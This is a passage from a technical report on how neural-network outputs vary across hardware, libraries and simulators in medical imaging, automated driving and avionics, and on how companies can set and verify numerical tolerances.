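This is a good example for a company to follow, but it has two gaps. One is that the researchers compared each program only with the reference outlines, so two outlines that are wrong in different places could get the same score. A Dice score between the two programs' outputs would have revealed such differences with little extra work.

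The test on 73 scans also hardly covered the resizing step, because those scans already had the resolution that the model needs. When Yamagishi and colleagues used 30 scans that did need resizing, 12 of 13 structures passed. The portal and splenic veins, counted as one structure, narrowly failed, with a confidence interval that reached −0.0105. They attribute the failure to small differences in how the programs resize images. They did not measure variation between repeated runs.

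### Whether scanner and reader variation matter more

Many radiologists would reasonably object that rounding differences are trivial compared with the variation they already deal with. The same patient can get a different result from another scanner, scan protocol or reader.

In *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time*, Kondrateva, Barg and Vasiliev (2025) used FastSurfer to analyse 15 scans of one healthy volunteer. The left hippocampus measured between 4.42 and 4.44 cm³ over five days on one scanner, and between 4.16 and 4.53 cm³ on other scanners. *Longitudinal Changes in Neuromelanin MRI Signal in Parkinson's Disease* reports a Dice score of 0.82 between two human examiners who measured the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain.

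In the table, the volume ranges are percentages of their midpoint, and the other percentages are the limits that the Dice scores imply.

| Source of variation | What was measured | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Random rounding | FastSurfer, lowest score in any region | Dice 0.9985, or at most 0.3% of volume |
| Five days on one scanner | Left hippocampus | 0.5% |
| Different scanners | Left hippocampus | 8.5% |
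| Different scanners | Right amygdala | 21% |
| Two examiners | Substantia nigra | Dice 0.82, or at most 31% of volume |

The objection is clearly right about ordinary rounding in FastSurfer. Scanner variation in the hippocampus is nearly 30 times larger, though the comparison is rough because the structures differ. In a later study, *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain Tissue Segmentation Across MRI Scanners*, Kondrateva, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) ask whether doctors can reliably detect changes of 5% to 10% in small brain regions.

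The objection is much weaker for larger differences between platforms. FreeSurfer's average Dice score of 0.92 is compatible with volume changes of up to 15%, and a resizing fault can make a model miss a bleed it would otherwise detect.

Platform variation also matters more once a hospital has controlled other sources of variation, because the variances (squared SDs) of independent sources add up. The SD of the volunteer's left hippocampal volume was 0.10 cm³ across scanners and 0.01 cm³ on one scanner. If differences between platforms added an SD of 0.01 cm³, the total SD would rise by about 40% on one scanner, from 0.010 to 0.014 cm³, but only from 0.100 to 0.1005 cm³ across scanners.

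In *Scan-rescan reliability assessment of brain volumetric analysis across scanners and software solutions*, Bürkle, Nazzal and colleagues (2025) scanned 12 healthy people twice on each of six scanners and analysed the images with seven programs. The choice of program affected the measured volumes more than the scanner did, and the researchers recommend keeping both fixed when following a patient. Their affiliations include the maker of one of the programs, though this has little bearing on that advice. They estimate that people with multiple sclerosis lose 0.5% to 1% of their brain volume a year. If a hospital replaced its workstation between two visits and this shifted the measured volume by 0.3%, the change could look like four to seven months of disease, or hide as much.

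A company can control its platform much more easily than it can control scanners or readers. It chooses which chips, libraries and settings to support, but it has to accept whatever scanner the hospital owns. The results of a clinical study at several hospitals usually include scanner variation. But if the company ran every scan on one server, they include no variation between platforms.

Averages are also a poor guide to individual patients. In the FlashSegmentator study, the average Dice score changed by about 0.00001, while the score for one structure in one patient changed by 0.026. That change may not have mattered clinically, but no one could have detected it from the average. A company should therefore give the assessor the average along with the largest individual changes and a list of the patients whose results crossed a threshold.

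## Measuring the effect on driving perception and simulation

Hospital software usually reads a scan once, but a driving system reads new camera images many times a second and steers by them. A disagreement between two platforms on a single image may have no effect, or it may delay braking, so the share of images on which they disagree is a poor guide to safety on the road.

### How one flip can delay braking

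Suppose a car's camera takes 10 images (frames) a second, and its detector reports a pedestrian when her score is at least 0.5. Because detectors produce false alarms, a program called a tracker links detections from frame to frame and confirms a pedestrian only after detections in three consecutive frames. The car brakes only for confirmed pedestrians. In frame 3, her score is 0.501 on the server and 0.499 on the car's chip.

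| Frame | Server's score | Detections in a row | Car's score | Detections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.470 | 0 | 0.470 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 1 | 0.520 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 2 | 0.499 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 3, confirmed | 0.550 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.580 | Confirmed | 0.580 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.610 | Confirmed | 0.610 | 3, confirmed |

The scores differ in one frame, by 0.002, but the car confirms the pedestrian two frames later. At 50 km/h, it travels 2.8 metres in those 0.2 seconds. If it would have stopped just short of her with the server's scores, braking at 8 m/s², it now reaches her at:

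√(2 × 8 × 2.8) ≈ 6.7 m/s, or about 24 km/h

The same flip in frame 5 would probably have changed nothing on the server, because many trackers keep a confirmed object for several frames after the detector loses it. At 10 frames a second, a rate of 1 flip in 10,000 frames means 3.6 flips an hour for each camera. The company needs to know how many of those flips occur just before the tracker would have confirmed an object.

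### Object detectors on different hardware

There seems to be less published evidence on detectors than on image classifiers. In Li's exploratory comparison, which included three detectors, detection models agreed less with the reference when PyTorch's compiler had optimized them. Models that outline regions were more stable.

Li attributes this to the change in box ranking described earlier. A detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes for one pedestrian, then keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that overlap it, a step called non-maximum suppression. If two boxes tie, their order in the list can determine which one the detector keeps. The two boxes may be a few pixels apart, so the choice can make the tracker's estimate of the pedestrian's speed jump.

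Sorting the boxes by score and then by position restored agreement in Li's example, but this only settles exact ties. If two boxes score 0.8000001 and 0.8000002 on one platform, rounding can still reverse their order on another.

A car maker could usefully copy the test designs of two agricultural projects. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) replays identical stored images on a laptop GPU, a Jetson (NVIDIA's small computer for robots and other devices) and a Raspberry Pi, with the laptop as the baseline for accuracy. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) describes building 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a fruit detector on a Jetson and measuring the accuracy of each version separately. A car maker should also compare the detections frame by frame.

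Developers often have to compile a model on the device that will run it. *Jetson-ORB-SLAM3* (2026) explains that TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up trained models, compiles a model into an "engine" specific to the GPU design and library version. A data-centre GPU of another design therefore can't normally run an engine compiled for the car's GPU. Developers of driverless cars cover far more distance in simulation and replays of recorded drives than on roads, and they do most of this virtual testing in data centres, so most of their test distance may come from a different build of the model than the one in the car.

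### When the car's actions change what it sees

Replaying a recorded drive is an open-loop test because the images stay the same whatever the model outputs. On the road, and in many simulations, the loop is closed, meaning the car's actions change its later inputs. If the car brakes slightly later, every image after that is different.

*VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of computing variation on a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Some GPU kernels gave slightly different results from run to run, which moved the first planned path by a few centimetres, and the simulation loop amplified the difference. The planner averaged about 26 points out of 100 across 420 simulated scenarios. When 54 scenarios were rerun on the same GPU model, a single scenario's score had a standard deviation of 12 points. For 55 scenarios on a different GPU model, the standard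 deviation was 16 points.

If the sources of variation are independent, more than half of the variance on the new GPU (144 of 256) would have arisen even if the GPU had not changed. With so few scenarios, the gap between 12 and 16 is uncertain.

The average score changed by 1.4 points on the different GPU, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.4 to +7.3. The test could therefore have missed a change as large as the planner's 4.7-point lead over its nearest competitor. Because the score is an average, better driving in some scenarios could also have offset new crashes in others.

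*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated robot arms step by step to find where such differences begin. The researchers first kept the model, starting position and GPU type the same and changed only the CPU. In one task, the simulated physics differed after the first step, the images at step 54, the robot's actions at step 58 and the outcome at step 88. When they changed only the GPU, the model's actions differed first, at step 10, and the physics differed afterwards.

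The CPU change therefore altered the simulator first, while the GPU change altered the model. Repeat runs on the same machine were bitwise identical, so neither difference was run-to-run variation. But hardware changes don't always affect results. In another benchmark, 50 test sequences gave identical results on two kinds of CPU.

### Simulators that give different results for the same scenario

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues tested CARLA, a popular driving simulator built on a video game engine, in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). They ran each of six T-junction scenarios 1,000 times. The vehicles followed fixed waypoints under a simple controller, so a neural network could not have caused the variation between runs.

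In the worst case, the standard deviation of a vehicle's position reached 59 cm. The researchers had set a tolerance of 1 cm, because a larger error could turn a near miss into a collision. CARLA stayed within this tolerance in every scenario only when they kept the processor load at or below 75% and ignored everything after a collision. Simulations in data centres may exceed that load, because operators often run many jobs on one machine to save money.

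The variation can also be rare. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three differed by more than about 10 cm. A company that ran such a test 10 times would have a 3% chance of seeing one of these deviations, and running it 100 times would raise the chance to 26%.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) examined whether tests passed or failed. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for a fifth, and ran every test ten times on one computer. The ranges below cover different requirements, such as staying in lane or keeping clear of other vehicles.

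| Simulator | Driving system | Tests that both passed and failed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in controller | 4% to 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, several neural networks | 0% to 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, one neural network | 0% to 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver | 22% to 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver, lane keeping only | 1% |

The 74% comes from one requirement in one set-up, so it isn't a typical rate. Discarding the inconsistent tests would be a mistake. The researchers watched videos of 40 of them, and only one broke the laws of physics. Most of the others showed unstable control or small variations in otherwise normal driving, and some of these ended in a crash. With Pylot, running each test once found 19 cases of driving too close to another vehicle, while running each test ten times found 66.

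In a later study, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tried to isolate the simulator's contribution by running 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a fixed neural network. In 40 scenarios, the number of safety violations changed between runs. At one four-way stop, the car passed safely, got stuck, hit another car, or got stuck and then hit both a car and a motorcyclist, depending on the run.

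A GPU can give different results from the same weights, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore can't attribute all of this variation to the simulator just because the network's weights were frozen. A second simulator, MetaDrive, gave identical results in all 200 of its scenarios, but with a much smaller network and simpler sensor data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of CARLA's variation came from the simulator. The study also used an old version of CARLA, and later releases are supposed to be more repeatable.

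Simulators that run their physics on GPUs have similar problems. *GPUSimBench* (2026) reports differences between runs, and between copies of a scene running in parallel, even with every random seed fixed. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses a proposed remedy in which a test is run on two simulators and results on which they agree are trusted more. This may expose a simulator's quirks, but if both run the driving model on the same data-centre GPU, their agreement is no evidence of how the model will behave on the car's chip.

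### The same answer, too late

A deployed model's outputs can match the reference bit for bit, yet the car can still drive differently because the model runs more slowly. For example, the detector might take 80 milliseconds per frame on the server and 120 on the car's chip, while the camera delivers a frame every 100. If the chip always takes the newest frame when it finishes the previous one, it skips about one frame in six, so the tracker takes longer to collect three detections.

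Many simulations hide this because they pause until the model has finished. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the car followed each plan for 0.25 seconds before receiving the next, but the planner typically took 1.12 seconds to produce one on a powerful workstation GPU, so the simulator waited. A real car at 50 km/h would have travelled nearly 16 metres in those 1.12 seconds. Pausing is a sensible way to compare planners, but the scores don't show how the planner would perform in real time.

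Louloudakis and colleagues found that some compiler optimizations made image classifiers up to 81% slower without changing any labels, so a company that compared only the outputs would have missed the slowdown.

When a simulation doesn't pause, differences in speed can change its results even on a single computer. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 repeats of one simulated drive gave varying results despite identical settings. One cause was that the simulator's programs ran without waiting for each other, so small changes in computing time altered the order of events. The other was a motion controller whose calculations varied from run to run.

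### Comparing the server with the car

The company can separate these sources of variation by holding the other two fixed.

| Source | Hold fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The driving commands, with no model running | Repeat the simulation |
| Model | The recorded sensor data, with unlimited time for each frame | Repeat on the server, then move to the car's chip |
| Timing | The recorded sensor data and the chip | Replay at the original speed, without pausing |

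The second row is the natural place to start. The company replays the same sensor logs on the server and on a test board with the car's chip, after running the server twice to learn how much it varies by itself. It then compares the results at three levels:

- **Frame:** which detections appear on only one platform, and how far the boxes move
- **Track:** when each object is confirmed or lost, and which objects are never confirmed
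- **Trajectory:** how far apart the planned paths are, and when braking begins.

In the pedestrian example, the frame comparison shows one flip in six frames, the track comparison shows a delay of 0.2 seconds, and the trajectory comparison shows that braking begins 2.8 metres further on. An assessor who saw only the frame comparison couldn't tell whether the flip mattered.

Replaying recorded images can show where two platforms begin to diverge, but it can't show where the car would end up, because the images don't change if the car brakes late. The company therefore needs to repeat a sample of scenarios with hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the complete vehicle computer controls a simulated car in a closed loop. This can also serve as the testing on the target computer that ISO 26262 calls for. The simulator has to stay on the same machine with the same settings, or its own variation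 will be mixed up with the model's.

The sample should include the scenarios with the largest differences in replay, where problems are most likely, and others chosen at random. Without the random scenarios, the company can't estimate how often the platforms differ overall, and it would miss problems that develop only in a closed loop.

Each scenario needs several runs on both platforms. Osikowicz and colleagues' rule of thumb for checking a simulator is at least 30 scenarios with 10 runs each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. Ten runs per scenario are enough to reveal frequent variation but too few to compare crash rates. If the car crashes in 1 of 10 runs with the server and 3 of 10 with the vehicle computer, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. Even with no crashes in 10 independent runs, the true crash rate in that scenario could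 be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

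## Setting how much numerical difference to allow

After measuring how much a model's outputs differ between platforms, a company has to decide how much difference to allow. The medical, road and aviation rules don't specify a tolerance. Some engineers think the company shouldn't need one, because it should either allow no difference or repeat its tests on the product's own computer.

The debate is most advanced in aviation. Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, have published a method for calculating a tolerance from a model's requirements. It could be useful well outside aviation, but one of its formulas appears to make the tolerance too large.

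### Demanding identical outputs

Gauffriau and colleagues take the strictest view, that the aircraft's computer should reproduce the training software's execution exactly. An assessor can check this without understanding the model. Any bit that differs is a defect, so there is no tolerance that anyone must defend or could quietly loosen to get a late release approved. Harmless rounding differences also can't mask a conversion fault.

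The main objection is cost. The company has to work out how one version of the training framework orders every sum and approximates every function, then write flight software that does the same. Valot and colleagues consider this very expensive, and the work may not carry over to the framework's next version. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks*, add that forcing GPUs to give identical results often slows computation and makes it harder to mix different hardware.

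A test for bitwise identity also treats the server's rounding errors as correct. When Valot and colleagues ran a 32-bit model in 64-bit arithmetic, its outputs changed by up to 0.0000006. The 64-bit outputs were almost certainly closer to the exact answer, but they would have failed that test.

### Repeating every test on the target

The company can instead ignore the reference model's results and verify the deployed model from the beginning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tends to favor this approach. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324, the draft aviation standard, emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the deployed product. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small input changes, then show that the deployed system meets them.

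EASA also asks the company to test the model again once it is deployed, checking its performance, its stability when inputs are noisy (objective IMP-09) and its robustness in adverse conditions such as fog (IMP-10). A company that follows EASA's paper will therefore repeat much of its verification whether or not it sets a tolerance.

This approach needs the fewest assumptions, because it doesn't matter why the outputs differ if the product still meets its requirements. But it can be slow. Suppose the maker of the head-scan model tests 2,000 scans, each in its original form and with 49 kinds of added noise. At 10 seconds a run, the 100,000 runs take about 12 days on each type of workstation. That is practical for a first release but probably not for every driver update.

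Full re-verification can also miss a fault. If the reference model comfortably exceeded the accuracy requirement, a deployed model with the wrong padding might still meet it. A company that repeats every test should therefore also compare the two models' outputs, which takes little extra work.

For a product that reads stored scans, repeating the tests is usually the best choice. This is impractical when the evidence comes from flight trials or a million simulated miles, or when the engineers who implement the model don't have the correct answers for the inputs they want to test.

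### Allowing a bounded difference

A reference model usually performs somewhat better than required. Valot and colleagues propose allowing performance to drop by up to this margin when the model moves to the target computer. In the presentation *Precision Unveiled* (2025), Microsoft engineers Kamble, Choradia and colleagues similarly call for acceptable error margins between ordinary processors and AI accelerators. The draft ED-324 is compatible with this approach, since SAE International and EUROCAE describe it as performance-based.

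The aircraft-weight estimator mentioned earlier provides a simple example. Its outputs appear to be on a scale where a typical weight is around 0.7, because an average error of 0.053 amounts to about 8%. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take a requirement. The average error, ignoring signs, may not exceed 0.07.
2. Measure the reference model. Its average error on 4,288 test cases is 0.053.
3. Subtract to find the spare budget, which is 0.017.
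4. Find the tolerance, the largest change in any single output that can't exceed the budget. If no output moves by more than 0.017, the average error can't rise by more than 0.017, so the tolerance is also 0.017.
5. Run the reference and deployed models on the same inputs, and check that no pair of outputs differs by more than the tolerance.

The company repeats the first four steps for each requirement and keeps the smallest tolerance. Valot and colleagues did this for eight requirements, including these four:

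| Requirement | Measured | Required | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | At most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | At most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Bias, the average error with signs | −0.017 | Between −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.012 |
| R² | 0.841 | At least 0.83 | 0.008 |

R² is the share of the variation in the true weights that the model accounts for, where 1 is perfect. It gives the smallest tolerance, so no output may change by more than 0.008, roughly 1% of a typical weight.

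The last step of this method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the engineers can compare the two models on any inputs, including unlabelled ones chosen to strain the arithmetic. An assessor can also check the reasoning behind the tolerance.

The method requires a reference model that exceeds the performance requirement. If R² had been exactly 0.83, the budget and the tolerance would both have been zero, and the company would have had to reproduce the reference model's outputs exactly.

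### Results for the weight estimator

The weight estimator is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. Its input is 20 measurements at each of 16 time steps. None of the open-source code generators the team considered could handle the network's main operation, so the engineers rebuilt the network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated code from that. The comparison therefore also checked for mistakes in the manual work.

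| Number format | Computer | Largest difference from the reference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | Intel server | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | Intel server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | Embedded NXP processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | Intel server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | Intel server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Intel server | 0.003 | Yes |
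| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | Intel server | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | Intel server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | Intel server | 0.03 | No |

FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but BF16 uses more of its bits for range and fewer for precision. Its rounding steps are eight times as coarse as FP16's, which fits the roughly sevenfold larger difference. An assessor therefore needs to know which 16-bit format a company used.

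The result for the embedded processor is convincing, since the largest difference is more than 10,000 times smaller than the tolerance. The results for shorter formats are less directly useful because Valot and colleagues obtained them on a server. An embedded chip with its own 16-bit circuits might compute long sums differently.

In a follow-up, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2026) implemented the estimator on existing avionics computers and verified its requirements on that implementation. They consider the estimator suitable for functions such as on-board alerts.

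The tolerance depends heavily on the requirement, which the designer supplied. If the designer had required an R² of 0.80 instead of 0.83, the same formula would have given a tolerance of about 0.023, and BF16 would probably have passed. An assessor should ask why 0.83 is good enough for the aircraft, and whether the designer chose it before seeing the results.

### How much detail the model description needs

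The size of the difference also depends on how precisely the company describes the model to the engineers who implement it. On the four-level scale introduced earlier, SL0 specifies only the mathematics, SL1 adds the number format, SL2 the order of operations, and SL3 execution on named hardware. SL3 has to cover details as small as whether a number stays in a register, because some processors keep extra digits there and lose them when the compiler moves the number to memory.

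The more detailed the description, the less spare performance the reference model needs. In the weight estimator, the choice made at SL1 mattered most. Switching from 32-bit floating point to BF16 increased the largest numerical difference nearly 30,000-fold, while changing the processor, compiler and code at 32 bits had almost no effect.

For a network like this one, a company should therefore fix the number format first, and would struggle to justify the cost of SL3. This may not apply to large image models on GPUs, where kernel choice is more likely to affect the result.

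*SONNX* (Jenn, 2026) discusses the limits of the ONNX exchange format for certification and the need for a safety-related version. The working group's project, also called SONNX, is developing a clearer model format. It formally specifies each operation both as mathematics and as step-by-step code. These correspond roughly to SL0 and SL2, so an engineer could check the code against the mathematics.

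### A gap in the R² formula

The tolerance of 0.008 depends on a step that doesn't hold in general. The algebra is short. For each test case, let e be the reference model's error (its output minus the true weight) and d the difference between the deployed and reference outputs. The deployed model's error is then e + d, and its mean squared error is:

average of (e + d)² = average of e² + average of d² + 2 × average of (e × d)

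The average of e² is the reference model's own mean squared error. If no difference exceeds the tolerance ε, the average of d² is at most ε². The last average, of e × d, is harder to bound. Valot and colleagues limit it to ε times the size of the bias, which is 0.017.

That limit is correct if every output shifts by the same amount, but it can fail if some outputs move up and others down. In the worst case, every difference pushes its output further from the truth, so e × d is always positive. The average of e × d is then ε times the mean absolute error, which is 0.053.

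Two test cases are enough to show the problem. This example and the recalculation after it are not from the paper. Suppose the reference model's errors are +0.05 and −0.05, so its bias is zero, and the deployed model's outputs differ from the reference model's by +0.003 and −0.003. The errors grow to +0.053 and −0.053, and the mean squared error rises from 0.002500 to 0.002809. With a bias of zero, the published formula allows a rise of only ε², or 0.000009. The actual rise is 0.000309, about 34 times as much.

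To see what this does to the tolerance, start from the definition of R²:

R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the true weights

The published mean squared error is 0.005 and R² is 0.841, so the variance must be about 0.005 / 0.159 = 0.0314. The spare R² is 0.841 − 0.83 = 0.011. The mean squared error can therefore rise by 0.011 × 0.0314, or about 0.000346. The two limits on the last average give:

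With the bias: ε² + 2 × 0.017 × ε ≤ 0.000346, so ε ≤ 0.008

With the mean absolute error: ε² + 2 × 0.053 × ε ≤ 0.000346, so ε ≤ 0.003

The first line reproduces the published tolerance. The second gives a tolerance that is less than half as large and holds whatever the signs of the differences. The inputs are rounded, so 0.003 is approximate.

The paper's appendix gives the limit based on the bias without stating an assumption that would justify it. A separate derivation, for a measure called explained variance, assumes that the average difference shrinks to zero as the number of tests grows. That assumption wouldn't justify the limit, because the average difference in the two-case example is already zero.

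The published formula would be reasonable if the differences d were unrelated to the reference model's errors e. The average of e × d would then be close to the average of e times the average of d, which is at most ε times the size of the bias. This assumption is plausible for ordinary rounding. It is less plausible for a very short number format that cuts off high values, because models often underestimate the highest values already, so the two errors would add up.

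With or without the correction, the 32-bit version passes and BF16 fails. The result for FP16 is unclear because its largest difference is printed as 0.003, right at the corrected limit, and rounding hides which side it is on. The FP16 version may still meet the R² requirement. Calculating R² directly from its outputs on the 4,288 labelled cases would show whether it does on the test set.

The second network, which estimates loads on a helicopter, has a published tolerance of 0.015. The paper marks BF16 and 14-bit integers as failing, even though the largest difference it prints for each is 0.01, which is within that tolerance. The paper may cut off the remaining digits, so that 0.018 would appear as 0.01.

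They may instead have applied a stricter limit than the one they printed. A tolerance based on this network's mean absolute error (0.033) would be about 0.003, which would fit every pass and fail mark in the table. There is no direct evidence that they did this. A company that copies the method should keep the unrounded differences so that an assessor can check each mark.

### Tolerances for classifiers

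A classifier's accuracy doesn't change smoothly as its scores move, so no simple formula links the two. Valot and colleagues suggest making a lookup table instead. A company picks several score shifts, works out the worst accuracy each could cause on the test set, and chooses the largest shift for which that accuracy still meets the requirement.

Under the margin rule explained at the start, a correct answer stays correct if its margin is more than twice the shift. If the product compares one score with a threshold, the margin only needs to be more than the shift.

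Suppose the head-scan model detects 180 of 200 bleeds, a sensitivity of 90%, and the requirement is 88%. It can afford to lose four. The company counts the detected bleeds whose scores are only just above the threshold:

| Largest shift in score | Detected bleeds that could be lost | Worst-case sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 89.5% |
| 0.005 | 3 | 88.5% |
| 0.010 | 6 | 87.0% |
| 0.020 | 11 | 84.5% |

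A tolerance of 0.005 is safe on these scans, but 0.010 is not. Sensitivity falls in steps, one patient at a time, so interpolating between the rows, as Valot and colleagues propose, may not give a safe tolerance. Interpolation would give about 0.0067. If the fourth, fifth and sixth bleeds all score 0.506, a shift of that size could make the model miss all six, reducing sensitivity to 87%.

The company can avoid this by sorting the detected bleeds by their distance from the threshold. It can accept losing four of these detections, so the tolerance has to be smaller than the distance of the fifth-closest bleed. It then does the same for false alarms on the 1,800 scans without a bleed, and uses the smaller of the two tolerances. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for these two calculations, because most of the scans are negative and a fairly large loss of sensitivity would hardly change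 it.

This tolerance protects the overall sensitivity, but four patients whose bleeds the server detected might still go home undiagnosed. If the company considers that unacceptable, it can require the same decision on every bleed the server detected. The tolerance then depends on how close the nearest of those bleeds' scores is to the decision threshold.

### Tolerances for detectors

An object detector outputs a class and a box. Testers usually count a box as correct if its class is right and its overlap with the true box is high enough. They measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and often require an IoU of at least 0.5.

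Valot and colleagues move the corners of each predicted box by the proposed tolerance, in whichever direction reduces the IoU most. They then recalculate average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects and false detections, and record the result in a lookup table.

The same shift in pixels matters much more for small objects. Suppose a nodule's true box is 10 by 10 pixels, and the model predicts an 8-by-8 box in the middle of it. The IoU is 64/100, or 0.64. If each edge moves inwards by half a pixel, the predicted box shrinks to 7 by 7, the IoU falls to 0.49 and the detection no longer counts. For a lesion ten times as wide, with a predicted box of 80 by 80 pixels, the same shift lowers the IoU only from 0.64 to 0.62. A company should therefore make a separate table for small findings, or express the tolerance as a fraction of the box's width.

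The detection method is incomplete because it shifts the boxes but not their scores. Li's comparison of detectors showed that a tiny change in score can make the software keep a different box, whose edges may be several pixels away. Engineers can address this by setting separate tolerances for the raw scores and boxes, before the software chooses which boxes to keep. They would then have to rerun that choice with shifted scores, but finding the worst combination of shifts for hundreds of overlapping boxes is hard.

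Valot and colleagues describe the lookup tables but tested only the two networks that estimate quantities. A company that uses the tables for scans or camera images will have to supply its own evidence that they work.

### Why a test-set bound doesn't cover every input

A tolerance is the largest difference allowed between the outputs, and a bound is a limit that the difference cannot exceed. To show that the deployed model always stays within its tolerance, the company needs a bound that covers every input the product could receive. Valot and colleagues instead use the largest difference on the test set, which they acknowledge is not a proof.

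The next input could produce a larger difference, for instance if an intermediate value is too large for the number format (above 65,504 in FP16). Even if the 4,288 test cases were independent and typical, finding no difference above the tolerance would show only, with 95% confidence, that such differences occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,400 cases.

On the labelled test set itself, the tolerance isn't really necessary, because the company can calculate the deployed model's R² directly. The tolerance is more valuable for comparisons on other inputs. Valot and colleagues suggest stating the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it and choosing inputs specifically to test that claim. (A later section covers how to choose them.)

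Mathematical analysis can provide a bound for all inputs within a stated range by assuming the worst possible rounding at every step. These bounds tend to be very loose. For individual operations in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, Yao and colleagues measured differences between four types of GPU that were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds.

The 32-bit weight estimator might have enough room for such a loose bound, because even 1,000 times its largest measured difference is 0.0007, well within the corrected tolerance of 0.003. Bounds for a whole network can be looser still, though, because the worst cases build up from layer to layer. The FP16 version has no room, so its maker would need a much tighter analysis or have to rely on tests.

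A valid bound on rounding error may also be too loose to use as a tolerance. Yao and colleagues deliberately altered a language model's intermediate values within the worst-case bounds and changed the result in up to 2.4% of attempts. None of their attacks succeeded when they used limits based on measured differences. A company that used worst-case bounds as its tolerance could therefore miss a damaging fault.

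Developers can also choose the arithmetic so that the bound holds by design. Teuber (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, uses a tool that selects number formats to guarantee a given error bound, and applies the approach to adaptive cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. These are much smaller problems than reading a CT scan. For one version of the cruise control, the existing safety rules could not tolerate errors in the output, so Teuber had to modify them before verifying that the car would stay safe with a bounded error.

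## Reducing the difference with fixed platforms, deterministic software and integer arithmetic

If the deployed model's outputs differ from the reference model's by more than the tolerance, the company has to reduce the difference. It should first repair conversion faults, such as wrong padding or a wrong resizing method, because the remedies below deal only with rounding, the order of addition and the choice of kernels.

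Some of these remedies make all the machines a company sells agree with one another but leave them slightly different from the reference model. The company can often remove that difference by applying the same remedy to the reference model and repeating the evaluation, if that is practical.

### Fixing the platform

The simplest remedy is to sell the head-scan model for use on only one named processor, with fixed versions of the driver, libraries and compiled model. The company installs these together, gives them a single version number and blocks automatic updates. It should also fix the number of processor cores and the batch size, since both can affect the order in which numbers are added.

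The GPU has to be on the list because software only partly controls the order in which a matrix multiplication combines numbers. Software sets the order for large blocks of numbers, but the GPU's circuits fix the order within each small block. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that these circuits differ between GPU generations, so no setting can make them match.

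Many companies ship software in a container, a package that holds a program and its libraries, but the container doesn't determine which processor the program runs on. Some libraries, such as XNNPACK, which runs neural networks on ordinary processors, check which instructions the processor supports when the program starts and select kernels to match. Two hospitals using the same container can therefore end up running different kernels, as Schlögl and colleagues did with identical containers. A container also normally relies on the host computer's GPU driver.

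A list of installed software can also mislead. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra asked ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX models, to use XNNPACK. The program accepted the request without an error but used its default kernels in every run. A company should therefore record which kernels actually ran.

Fixing the platform doesn't reduce accuracy and reduces speed only slightly. It doesn't reduce the difference between the workstation's results and the research server's, but the company can buy another workstation and run its 2,000 scans on that. The main problem comes later, when the chip maker stops selling the part or the hospital needs a security update for the driver.

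### Making the software deterministic

Autotuning and atomic addition can make even a fixed configuration give different results from run to run. In atomic addition, thousands of GPU threads each add their result to a shared total as they finish. The order varies between runs, which changes the rounding.

Most deep learning frameworks have a deterministic mode that avoids nondeterministic operations. The company should switch it on and switch off autotuning. According to Intel's *Floating Point Conditional Numerical Reproducibility on CPU and GPU*, results from its mathematical library repeat only within a single executable program and with a constant number of threads. A stricter mode allows the number of threads to vary, but only for some functions.

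These settings give repeatability on one machine because they fix the order of each sum. They don't guarantee that two kinds of machine use the same order. Suppose two machines add 100,000,000, 3, 3 and 3 in 32-bit floating point, where the available numbers are 8 apart:

One at a time: ((100,000,000 + 3) + 3) + 3 = 100,000,000

In pairs: (100,000,000 + 3) + (3 + 3) = 100,000,008

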